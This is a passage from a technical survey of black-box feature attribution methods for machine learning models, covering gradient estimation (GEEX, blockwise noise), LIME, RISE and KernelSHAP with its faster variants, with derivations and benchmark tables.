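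With independent noise and enough queries, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference in the smoothed score. Cai and Wunder state this result for the original score f. They expand f around each point and argue that everything beyond the linear term averages out, which is true of quadratic terms but not cubic ones. For f(x) = x³, the estimator converges to 3x² + 3σ² instead of 3x².

In the loan example with σ = 1, GEEX would converge to 0.834 for income and 0.043 for years in the job. The total of 0.877 is slightly below 0.900, but the two features are in the right order and the sizes are close. To separate this smoothing error from sampling noise, a user can estimate F at both ends of the path by averaging the scores of noisy copies of x and of x′.

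A correct total does not show that the division among features is correct. Suppose the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 input shared a total of 1 equally, so that each value's true share was about 0.000004. If the random errors were equally large and uncorrelated, a standard error of 0.1 in the total would mean a standard error of about 0.0002 in each value, fifty times its share. The map would then be almost entirely noise, even though the total was close to 1.

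Other guarantees weaken in the same way. If the model ignores a feature, the exact gradient for that feature is zero, but the estimate is zero only on average. Cai and Wunder acknowledge this by describing their axioms as holding in a probabilistic sense.

### Deletion scores for GEEX

Cai and Wunder tested GEEX on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet). A small convolutional network classified the 28 × 28 greyscale images, and Inception-v3 classified the photographs. Every black-box method got 5,000 queries per explanation. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 on the greyscale images and 0.3 on ImageNet. The baseline was a black image for the greyscale images and a blurred copy of the photograph for ImageNet. GEEX also used blurred noise on ImageNet.

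Their score for the deletion test is the average fraction of the model's original confidence lost as pixels disappear:

$$\text{score}=\frac1\ell\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\left(1-\frac{f(x^{(i)})}{f(x)}\right)$$

Here x^(i) is the image without its i highest-ranked pixels, and ℓ is the number of deletions. A higher score is better, unlike the area that Petsiuk and colleagues report, for which lower is better. The table shows the results when baseline values replace the deleted pixels. LIME, one of the competing methods, fits a linear surrogate to masked copies of the image.

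| Method | Needs | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEEX | Queries | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| Integrated gradients | Exact gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 |
| SmoothGrad | Exact gradients | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 |
| Raw gradient estimate | Queries | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 |
| Random order | Nothing | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 |

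GEEX beat the other query-based explainers on all three datasets. Its lead over integrated gradients on MNIST is only 0.003, and the table has no margins of error. Cai and Wunder attribute the lead to a smoother approximation of the path integral. That is plausible, but GradientSHAP could smooth exact gradients in the same way with far less sampling noise, so the smoothing is not an advantage of estimated gradients over exact ones.

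The number of features explains much of the gap on ImageNet. Making 5,000 queries in mirrored pairs gives 2,500 directions. The ideal cosine similarity between the estimate and the gradient at a single point is about 0.87 for the 784 pixels of a digit and 0.10 for the 268,203 values of a photograph. Cai and Wunder found that the ImageNet score of GEEX moved towards that of integrated gradients as they increased the number of queries.

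On ImageNet, deleting pixels in the order given by the raw gradient estimate did worse than deleting them at random. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, even though it uses exact gradients, so estimation error can't be the main cause. Cai and Wunder attribute this to saturation. Another possible explanation is the sign of the gradient, assuming that they ranked pixels by signed values. A positive gradient means that the score rises when the pixel gets brighter. Deletion replaces the pixel with its blurred value, which is brighter about as often as it is darker, so deleting the pixels with the largest positive gradients can raise the score as easily as lower it. On the greyscale datasets, deletion replaces pixels with black, so it can only darken them. The raw estimate did far better than random order there, which fits this explanation.

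GEEX and integrated gradients avoid the problem by multiplying by x_i − x′_i. To first order, replacing one pixel with its baseline value lowers the score by the gradient times this difference, so maps that include the factor have an advantage in the test. With Gaussian noise instead of baseline values in the deleted pixels, GEEX's lead over the raw estimate on ImageNet shrank from 0.41 to 0.18. The experiment did not include a map that multiplies the gradient at the input by the difference without integrating along the path, so it cannot show how much of the improvement comes from integration.

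For an image that the model classified as trousers, both GEEX and integrated gradients highlighted the legs. For a dress, they highlighted the pixels at the bottom middle. Cai and Wunder infer that the classifier tells the two apart by the gap between the legs. The blurrier RISE maps did not support this conclusion. Black pixels receive no attribution when the baseline is black, so the trouser map could not have highlighted the gap itself, and the inference depends on comparing the trouser map with the dress map.

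### Perturbing one block at a time

Zhang and colleagues address the variance of the likelihood-ratio estimate on large images. Their blockwise version picks a random rectangle for each query, adds noise only inside it and leaves the rest of the image alone. Let J_k be a mask with 1 inside the block and 0 outside, and let ρ be the probability that a block covers a given pixel. With Gaussian noise z_k, the estimate is

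$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\,\rho\,\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x+J_k\odot z_k)\,(J_k\odot z_k)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Dividing by ρ compensates for the queries that leave a pixel untouched. As σ approaches zero, the average of the estimate approaches the exact gradient.

The explainer can use the estimated gradient ĝ as a saliency map or pass it to a white-box method such as SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. When the model returns only a label, Zhang and colleagues replace the score with the distance between the predicted and correct classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They also tried the approach on GPT-Vision, which returned only text.

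Blocks help because noise elsewhere in the image disturbs the measurement of each pixel. Zhang and colleagues compare the variance for small σ when both versions perturb a pixel the same number of times, N. Writing g for the exact gradient, their result is approximately

$$\text{whole image: } \frac1N\Big[\frac{f^2}{\sigma^2}+2g_i^2+\sum_{k\ne i} g_k^2\Big],\qquad \text{blocks: } \frac1N\Big[\frac{f^2}{\sigma^2}+2g_i^2+\rho\sum_{k\ne i} g_k^2\Big]$$

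Blocks reduce only the last term, the disturbance from other pixels. But perturbing each pixel N times takes N/ρ queries with blocks, so blocks that cover a tenth of the image need ten times as many queries. With the same number of queries, the disturbance from other pixels is the same in both versions and the other terms are 1/ρ times larger with blocks, so by this calculation blocks make the estimate worse.

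Blocks could still help when σ is large, because the calculation assumes a nearly linear model and that may not hold for large changes to the image. With σ = 1, adding noise to all 150,528 values of an image moves it a distance of about 388, while adding noise to a tenth of them moves it about 123. The shorter move leaves more of the picture recognisable.

### Measured similarity to the exact gradient

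Zhang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between their whole-image estimates and the gradient from backpropagation. The next table compares their results with the ideal √(q/(q + d)) for images of 224 × 224 × 3 values, counting each noisy copy as one direction.

| Noisy copies | Measured similarity | Ideal similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.8% | 8.1% |
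| 10,000 | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| 100,000 | 20.5% | 63.2% |

The value for 10 copies is higher than the formula allows for a linear model, and the paper does not explain why. At 1,000 copies, the measured value matches the formula. Above that, the measured values are far lower than the formula predicts. If the sampling of directions were the only source of error, going from 1,000 to 10,000 copies would have tripled the similarity, but it rose by less than 50%.

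Two known sources of error could account for the shortfall. The estimator doesn't subtract a baseline from the score, so the score's constant part adds noise. The smoothed gradient can also point in a different direction from the exact gradient. The five values don't show how much each source contributed.

The similarity rose from 14.8% with blocks half the size of the image to 38.5% with blocks a tenth of its size. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of queries behind these figures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the blocks and how much from extra queries. By the ideal formula, a similarity of 38.5% would require about 26,000 whole-image directions.

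Even a cosine similarity of 38.5% corresponds to an angle of 67 degrees between the estimated and true gradients, and only 15% of the estimate's squared length lies along the true gradient. At a similarity of 11.4%, that share is 1.3%.

### How an inaccurate gradient can score well

Despite the low similarity, the maps did well on the deletion and insertion tests. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet validation images that all their models classified correctly. They estimated gradients with 1,000 noisy copies, a 3 × 3 arrangement of blocks and a noise variance of 1.0, and tested four networks. These are the scores for ResNet-18, where lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion:

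| Saliency map | Deletion, exact | Deletion, estimated | Insertion, exact | Insertion, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 15.7 | 15.4 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 13.9 | 12.4 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| Gradient variance | 12.1 | 11.2 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.9 | 10.3 | 62.2 | 64.8 |

The gradient-variance map highlights pixels whose gradient changes most between noisy copies. The estimated version scored better on both tests for all four maps on all four networks, by 0.92 points on average. RISE scored 13.3 and 60.3 on ResNet-18 with 8,000 queries, but the query budgets may have been very different. Integrated gradients used 50 steps, so if each step had its own 1,000 copies, one map took at least 50,000 queries.

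Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoothing. They argue that the noise averages away erratic local detail in the gradient and leaves the more robust features. SmoothGrad adds noise for the same purpose and beat the plain gradient in their own tests, which is good reason to expect some benefit.

Their results also allow a rough check of how much smoothing explains, because the estimated plain gradient and exact SmoothGrad both used a noise variance of 1.0. If smoothing were the full explanation and sampling noise did no harm, the two should score about the same. On ResNet-18, the estimated plain gradient improved the deletion score from 15.7 to 15.4, while exact SmoothGrad reached 13.9. On DenseNet-121, the estimated plain gradient improved the score from 14.8 to 14.5, close to exact SmoothGrad's 14.4. The comparison isn't exact, because blockwise noise smooths only one part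 of the image at a time, but it suggests that smoothing is at most part of the explanation.

The other possibility is that the tests do not measure gradient accuracy. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas deletion replaces whole pixels and eventually most of the image. The deletion test also uses only the order of the pixels' attributions, not their sizes, so a map that picks out roughly the right region can do well even if its individual values are poor. Integrated gradients also multiplies the gradient estimate by the image's difference from the baseline, which adds some of the image's structure to the map however noisy the estimate is.

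Together, the two papers support this second explanation. In Cai and Wunder's ImageNet test, SmoothGrad's exact gradients scored below random order. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, estimates with low similarity to the exact gradients scored better than those gradients. An accurate gradient is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good deletion score. Zhang and colleagues report no score for random order, so their results don't show how far above chance their maps are.

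An estimated map can differ from the exact gradient because of smoothing or sampling noise. A smoothed map accurately describes how the average score over noisy copies responds to each pixel, which may be more useful than the exact gradient. If the difference comes from sampling noise, much of the map is unrelated to the model and would change on the next run. A user can tell the two apart by making a second map with fresh noise. If two independent maps have a cosine similarity of r, each has a similarity of about √r with the map that unlimited queries would give. Two maps with a similarity of 0.01 would therefore each have a similarity of only about 0.1 with that map, regardless of their deletion scores.

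### Successors since 2025

Later work has moved away from perturbing every pixel independently. *GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) estimates gradients in a proxy space instead of the input space, which extends the approach from images to any type of input. It is also a path method, but it gives unbiased estimates of Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score over all possible orders of adding the features to the baseline.

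A known result from game theory shows how gradients along a path can yield Shapley values. Let each feature be present with probability p_i and otherwise take its baseline value, and let G(p) be the expected score. Then

$$\text{Shapley}_i=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

G is smooth even if the model is a decision tree, because it averages over combinations of present and absent features. For text, a feature can be a whole word, which one can remove but not change by a small amount.

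Shapley values can differ from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the path. For Shapley values, G = p₁p₂, since the output is 1 only if both features are present, and each feature gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective which answer to prefer. A user who switches from GEEX to GEFA may therefore see a different map even with unlimited queries.

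GEFA also aims to use queries more efficiently. Traditional Shapley value sampling compares the score with and without one feature, so each comparison gives information about only that feature. In a gradient estimate, every query contributes to every feature's attribution. Cai and colleagues report that GEFA produces better explanations than these traditional estimators in several settings.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, change the perturbations instead. Their method, FreeMCG, uses a diffusion model, which generates realistic images from noise, to produce K variations x_k of the input. An average over their scores then approximates the gradient multiplied by the covariance matrix C of the variations:

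$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_k-\bar x)\big(f(x_k)-\bar f\big)\approx C\,\nabla f(x)$$

where x̄ and f̄ are the averages of the variations and of their scores. The blurred noise in GEEX has the same effect, but its correlations come from a fixed filter and FreeMCG's from realistic images. Kim and colleagues prove that the estimate stays approximately within the directions in which realistic images vary, provided that the set of such images is nearly flat around the input and the variations lie on it.

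Kim and colleagues argue that ordinary gradients are hard to interpret because following them produces adversarial examples. Their gradient estimate, FreeMCG, largely removes such directions, and they use it for both attributions and counterfactuals. But if a classifier reacts to a pattern that no realistic image contains, FreeMCG will tend to hide it. The explanation also depends on how well the diffusion model represents the images in question. Because the estimate is meant to differ from the plain gradient, its cosine similarity with that gradient would not be a fair measure of accuracy.

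GEEX follows a straight path from a black or blurred image, and research on white-box methods has questioned both of these choices, which GEEX takes from integrated gradients. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (2026) finds that integrated gradients can be unreliable when the path crosses regions with noisy gradients, and constructs the path inside a generative model to keep it closer to realistic images. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2025) criticises fixed baselines, including constant and blurred images, for adding assumptions about colour, texture or frequency that do not match the model's behaviour. A larger query budget for GEEX would not address either criticism.

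## Attribution by masking or perturbing the input and fitting a surrogate

Masking methods keep some parts of the input, replace the others with baseline values and record the model's score, whereas GEEX adds noise to every pixel at once. A part can be a patch of an image, a word or a field in a loan application. Masking doesn't rely on small changes, so it works on decision trees and other step functions as well as on smooth models. The best-known masking methods, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE, make similar queries and differ mainly in how they weight the scores and combine them into an attribution.

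### Occlusion and redundant evidence

Occlusion removes one part of the input at a time. Let D be the set of all d parts, and let v(S) be the model's score when the input keeps only the parts in S and baseline values replace the rest. Occlusion attributes to part i the drop in score v(D) − v(D∖{i}). Computing this for every part takes d + 1 queries. On images, occlusion usually slides a blank window across the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues tested it with a window of 64 × 64 pixels, moved 8 pixels at a time.

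Removing one part at a time fails when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the input contains part A or part B, and 0 if it contains neither. When the input contains both, removing either one leaves the output at 1. Occlusion therefore attributes 0 to each part, although nothing else affects the output.

Shapley values avoid this by averaging over the orders in which the parts could arrive. If A arrives first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B arrives first, the roles are reversed. Each part gets ½. For d parts, the average is

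$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Occlusion uses only the term in which every other part is present. Computing the full sum requires the score of every subset, which takes 4 queries for two parts but 65,536 for an image divided into 16 patches.

### LIME fits a linear model to masked inputs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default procedure for images:

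1. Divide the image into d superpixels, which are patches of similar colour.
2. For each query, toss a fair coin for every superpixel. If z_j = 1, keep superpixel j. If z_j = 0, fill it with its mean colour.
3. Query the model and record the score y. The default is n = 1,000 queries.
4. Give a query that kept k superpixels the weight π = exp(−(1 − √(k/d))²/(2ν²)), with ν = 0.25, so that images closer to the original count for more.
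5. Fit the coefficients β by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\big(y_i-\beta_0-\beta^\top z_i\big)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|^2$$

6. Return the coefficients. Users usually look at the five superpixels with the largest positive ones.

The original version differs slightly in that it first picks at random how many parts to keep, and selects at most K features with the Lasso (a regression that sets many coefficients to zero) before fitting their weights. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

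Because of the weights in step 4, the coefficients of A and B depend on how many irrelevant parts the input has, even when the rule is the same. If A and B are the only parts, the query that removes both is the only one with a score of 0, but its weight is about 0.0003, against 0.50 for removing one and 1 for removing none. It therefore barely affects the fit, and each part gets a coefficient of about 0.001, nearly the same as with occlusion. If A and B are instead two superpixels among 100, a typical query removes about half of the superpixels. Removing one more changes the weight by only about 3%, so both coefficients are close to ½.

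For a very large ν, all the weights are equal. Garreau and Mardaoui show that with many queries the coefficient then becomes

$$\beta_j=2\big(\mathbb E[v\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[v]\big)=\mathbb E[v\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[v\mid z_j=0]$$

which is the average effect of keeping superpixel j when coin tosses decide the rest. They also tested a model that detects a shape only if all the superpixels containing it are present. With k such superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(k−1), and runs with 1,000 queries agreed with this. A shape spread over five superpixels therefore gets 1/16 for each, or 5/16 in total, although the model's output rises from 0 to 1. Unlike integrated gradients, LIME is not complete.

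Their guarantee that the coefficients converge requires a number of queries that grows with d⁷e^(4/ν²). At the default ν, the exponential factor alone is e⁶⁴, about 6 × 10²⁷, so the guarantee is useless in practice at 1,000 queries. They also found that for sufficiently smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. For a linear model, this is because both methods multiply each pixel's weight by the pixel's difference from its replacement value and sum the products.

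The surrogate cannot express some kinds of model behaviour. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain why. Masking a superpixel with its mean colour also changes little if its pixels are already close to that colour, so its coefficient can be near zero even if the model relies on it. And if the model is strongly non-linear near the input, there may be no linear surrogate that fits it. A user can detect a poor fit without further queries by comparing the surrogate's predictions with the scores already collected.

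LIME can still reveal gross errors. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation highlighted words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

### When a linear fit equals a smoothed gradient

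A linear surrogate can also use small continuous changes in place of masks, and it then estimates a gradient. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied such a version, called continuous LIME or C-LIME. It draws inputs a from a normal distribution N(x, Σ) around the original x, queries the model at each, and fits a linear function by ordinary least squares. All samples have equal weight, and there is no penalty or feature selection. With unlimited samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same explanation:

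$$\text{C-LIME}(x)=\text{SmoothGrad}(x)=\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{cov}\big(a,f(a)\big)$$

The i-th entry of cov(a, f(a)) is the covariance between feature i and the score. To prove the result for C-LIME, minimise E[(w·a + b − f(a))²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − w·x. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero and substituting this b gives

$$\big(\mathbb E[aa^\top]-xx^\top\big)\,w=\mathbb E[f(a)\,a]-\mathbb E[f(a)]\,x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Sigma w=\operatorname{cov}\big(a,f(a)\big)$$

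SmoothGrad converges to E[∇f(a)], and Stein's identity gives cov(a, f(a)) = Σ E[∇f(a)]. Multiplying both equations by Σ⁻¹ completes the proof. When Σ = σ²I, the Gaussian gradient estimator also estimates E[∇f(a)].

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but Stein's identity fails for functions with jumps. In the earlier example of a bank with an income threshold, C-LIME would match the likelihood-ratio estimate, while SmoothGrad would return zero. The least-squares part of the proof still holds in this case because it requires an invertible covariance matrix but not a smooth model.

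With a limited number of samples, the two methods differ. Agarwal and colleagues prove that each comes within ε of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples n satisfies

$$\text{SmoothGrad: } n\ge C\Big(\frac{g_{\max}}{\epsilon}\Big)^2\ln\frac d\delta,\qquad \text{C-LIME: } n\ge \frac{C\,d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\big(\epsilon\sigma^2,\;\epsilon\sigma^3/\|x\|,\;\|x\|,\;1/\sigma^2\big)^2}$$

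Here C is a constant in each bound, g_max is the maximum length of the gradient, and the C-LIME bound assumes scores between −1 and 1. With everything else fixed, the bounds differ by a factor of d because each SmoothGrad sample supplies all d partial derivatives, while each C-LIME query supplies one number. The same factor appeared in the error of random-direction estimates.

The C-LIME bound depends on ‖x‖ only because of how it is proved, since moving the origin doesn't change the slopes of a linear fit with an intercept. The proof of the SmoothGrad bound treats each coordinate separately, so the bound strictly needs an extra factor of d. An inequality for whole vectors, which *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) applies to Shapley values, removes this factor.

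In experiments, far fewer samples were enough. Agarwal and colleagues explained small neural networks trained on three datasets: simulated points (2 features), company bankruptcies (15) and online shopping sessions (11). The two explanations became nearly identical at about 100 perturbations, which is at least six queries per feature. At that ratio, explaining a prediction from the pixel values of a photograph would take about a million queries.

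If the model is exactly linear, a linear least-squares fit recovers its weights from d + 1 queries in general position, whereas the Gaussian estimator still has sampling error from its random directions.

The theorem does not cover default LIME, whose features are binary. A superpixel is either present or replaced, so the samples are not Gaussian and Stein's identity does not apply. Default LIME also weights the samples, penalises large coefficients and, for tabular data, divides numerical features into bins. The least-squares formula still holds for independent masks with equal weights, and gives cov(z_j, v)/(p(1 − p)) for a keep-probability of p. This is the same difference of averages that Garreau and Mardaoui derived, and the derivative of a different function from the one SmoothGrad smooths.

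### RISE averages masks instead of fitting a model

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, needs no regression. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the model's average score over random masks that keep that pixel. The procedure is:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is 1 with probability p = ½ and 0 otherwise.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending smoothly between cells, and crop it at a random offset.
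3. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the parts to remove, and query the model.
4. After N queries, add up the masks, each multiplied by its score, and divide by Np.

In one formula, with M_k(i) for the value of mask k at pixel i,

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N\,p}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_k)\,M_k(i)$$

The coarse grid reduces the number of possible masks from 2^(224×224) to 2⁴⁹, not counting the random offsets. Smooth edges also make the mask less likely to introduce a shape the classifier recognises.

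If the masks are binary and independent, RISE ranks pixels by a gradient. As in the Shapley formula behind GEFA, let G(p₁, …, p_d) be the expected score when each pixel i survives with probability p_i. Splitting the expectation by whether pixel i survives gives

$$G=p_i\,\mathbb E[f\mid M_i=1]+(1-p_i)\,\mathbb E[f\mid M_i=0]$$

The two conditional averages don't depend on p_i, so the derivative is their difference:

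$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial p_i}=\mathbb E[f\mid M_i=1]-\mathbb E[f\mid M_i=0]$$

With enough queries, S_i approaches E[f | M_i = 1]. Subtracting G and setting every p_i to p then gives

$$S_i-G=(1-p)\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial p_i}$$

G and 1 − p are the same for every pixel, so sorting pixels by S_i gives the same order as sorting them by the derivative. In the A-or-B example with p = ½, both parts have S = 1 and the mean score is ¾. The derivative is ½, so (1 − p) times the derivative is ¼, which equals the difference between S and the mean score.

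RISE's masks are smooth, so neighbouring pixels are not masked independently and the identity describes RISE only approximately. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes the same simplification when it describes RISE as the mean prediction with a pixel included. The identity does show that RISE and equally weighted LIME measure the same quantity when they use the same regions, replacement values and keep-probability. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that a single query is enough for an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of the whole gradient of G.

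The RISE formula, like a one-point gradient estimate, picks up avoidable noise from the constant part of the score, because the random masks keep some pixels more often than others. With 8,000 binary masks and p = ½, a constant score of c produces noise with a standard deviation of about 0.011c. Dividing each pixel's sum by the number of masks that kept it, instead of by Np, would remove this noise without further queries. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge noise in some of their maps and attribute it to sampling.

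"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" compares RISE with other methods on ImageNet photographs. These are the results for ResNet-50. Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores are better for insertion. Grad-CAM is a white-box method that combines a network's internal feature maps, weighted by their gradients.

| Method | Queries per image | Deletion | Insertion |
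|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | White-box | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | About 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |

The figure for occlusion assumes that every window stays inside the image. RISE also did best on a second network, VGG16, with 4,000 masks. But the black-box methods rank in exactly the order of their query budgets, so the comparison doesn't show which of them uses queries most efficiently.

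The maps can show which part of an image led to a wrong prediction. In a photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and RISE traced the "cow" score to the one black sheep.

### KernelSHAP recovers Shapley values by regression

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked which weights would make LIME's linear fit return Shapley values. They found a unique answer, the Shapley kernel:

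$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

Their method, KernelSHAP, samples subsets S, queries the model for each v(S), and solves

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\quad\text{with}\quad \phi_0=v(\varnothing),\;\;\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=v(D)$$

KernelSHAP returns the coefficients φ_i. The constraints make the fit match the scores of the empty and full sets exactly, because the kernel is infinite for both. They also make every estimate complete, however few subsets the user samples. An equivalent approach draws the masks from the Shapley kernel and weights them equally. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) uses this approach to place KernelSHAP in a common framework with other methods.

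In the A-or-B example, the constraints leave only the subsets {A} and {B} to fit, and both score 1. The fit minimises (1 − φ_A)² + (1 − φ_B)² subject to φ_A + φ_B = 1, so each part gets ½.

Unlike LIME's kernel, the Shapley kernel is symmetric. It gives a subset with only one part present the same weight as a subset with only one part missing, even though the image with one part present looks much less like the original. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's weights as a heuristic choice that can break completeness or consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, that feature's attribution must not fall.

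These methods all use the derivative of G with respect to a part's keep-probability, evaluated where every part has the same keep-probability p. Occlusion uses the derivative at p = 1, LIME and RISE use it at p = ½, and the Shapley value is its average over all p from 0 to 1. For each of k parts, the derivative is (1 − p)^(k−1) if any one part is enough for a score of 1, and p^(k−1) if the model needs all k.

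| Method | Keep-probability | Any one of k parts is enough | All k parts are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME with equal weights | ½ | 1/2^(k−1) | 1/2^(k−1) |
| RISE, score minus mean | ½ | 1/2^k | 1/2^k |
| Shapley values | Average from 0 to 1 | 1/k | 1/k |

Occlusion misses redundant parts, but it is the only method in the table that distinguishes them from parts that are all necessary. A Shapley value of ½ doesn't show whether the model would still reach its decision without part A, but the occlusion score does.

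KernelSHAP users must also decide how to replace missing features. A fixed baseline needs one query per subset. Lundberg and Lee instead average over plausible values of the missing features, usually assuming that features are independent. Averaging over 100 rows of data takes 100 queries per subset.

### Fewer queries for the same Shapley values

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that KernelSHAP's sampling error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sampled subsets, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many subsets. They also derive a formula for the standard error, which was already accurate at 256 samples in an example with four features. Most improvements since then aim to reduce the error for a given number of sampled subsets.

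**Paired sampling** queries the complement of every sampled subset as well. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this helps. Any v splits into an odd part, which changes sign when S and its complement Sᶜ trade places, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2}+\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

Only the odd component of a function v affects its Shapley values. If part i joins the set S in one order, it joins the complement of S ∪ {i} in the reverse order. When v is even, the contributions of i in these two orders are v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) and v(S) − v(S ∪ {i}), which cancel. The models "A or B" and "A and B" have identical Shapley values because they differ only by an even function, which is 1 when exactly one part is present and 0 otherwise.

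Pairing makes the regression fit the odd and even parts separately, which removes the noise that the even part would otherwise add. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP is exact if features interact at most in pairs and the sampled subsets determine a unique fit. With such interactions, averaging over a single random order and its reverse is also exact and takes only 2d queries.

Pairing takes two queries per sample, so it is not always worthwhile. Li and colleagues prove that pairing reduces the error of their unbiased estimator whenever v(S)v(Sᶜ) is positive on average. Pairing therefore helps when v is a class probability, which is never negative, but it isn't guaranteed to help when v can take either sign. They also show that, for bounded scores, a number of queries proportional to (d/ε²) log(1/δ) keeps the total error below ε with probability 1 − δ, using memory that grows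 linearly with d.

Leverage scores measure how strongly one observation can influence a regression. Sampling subsets in proportion to their leverage scores, as in LeverageSHAP by Musco and Witter, means picking a subset size uniformly at random and then a random subset of that size. Sampling from the Shapley kernel instead favours very small and very large subsets. With 100 features, it picks a subset of size 1 about 25 times as often as one of size 50. For a fixed failure probability and d features, roughly d log d + d/ε leverage samples guarantee a linear fit whose weighted squared error is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible. This guarantee is weak for the Shapley values if the best linear fit is poor.

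**Polynomial regression** adds terms for combinations of features, which helps when a linear model fits poorly. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, prove that the Shapley values of the fitted polynomial converge to those of the model, whichever combinations the polynomial includes. PolySHAP computes these values by dividing each combination's coefficient equally among its members. For instance, "A or B" equals z_A + z_B − z_A z_B, so A gets 1 − ½ = ½. They also prove that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a paired second-order polynomial, so PolySHAP improves on paired KernelSHAP only from the third order upwards. A full third-order polynomial has 469 terms for 14 features but 36,050 for 60, and fitting it requires more queries than terms.

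**Regression adjustment** corrects an imperfect surrogate instead of relying on it. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a surrogate g, compute its Shapley values exactly, and estimate the remainder by sampling:

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(v-g)$$

The sampling noise depends on the size of v − g, so a surrogate g that fits v closely leaves little noise. The surrogate can be a set of boosted decision trees, whose Shapley values are quick to compute. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method fits g on some subsets and computes the correction on others. Witter and colleagues report errors up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. At small budgets, the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP does better.

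OddSHAP, the estimator in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, codes each feature as +1 if present and −1 if absent. A product of an odd number of features is then an odd function, because it changes sign when a subset is replaced by its complement. OddSHAP samples each subset together with its complement, fits boosted trees to find the most important odd products, and runs the regression on only those products.

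The same paper compares these estimators using the same number of queries for each, roughly 100 per feature. The table gives mean squared errors in units of 10⁻⁵, with the number of features in brackets. Permutation sampling, the oldest method in the table, averages over random orders of the features.

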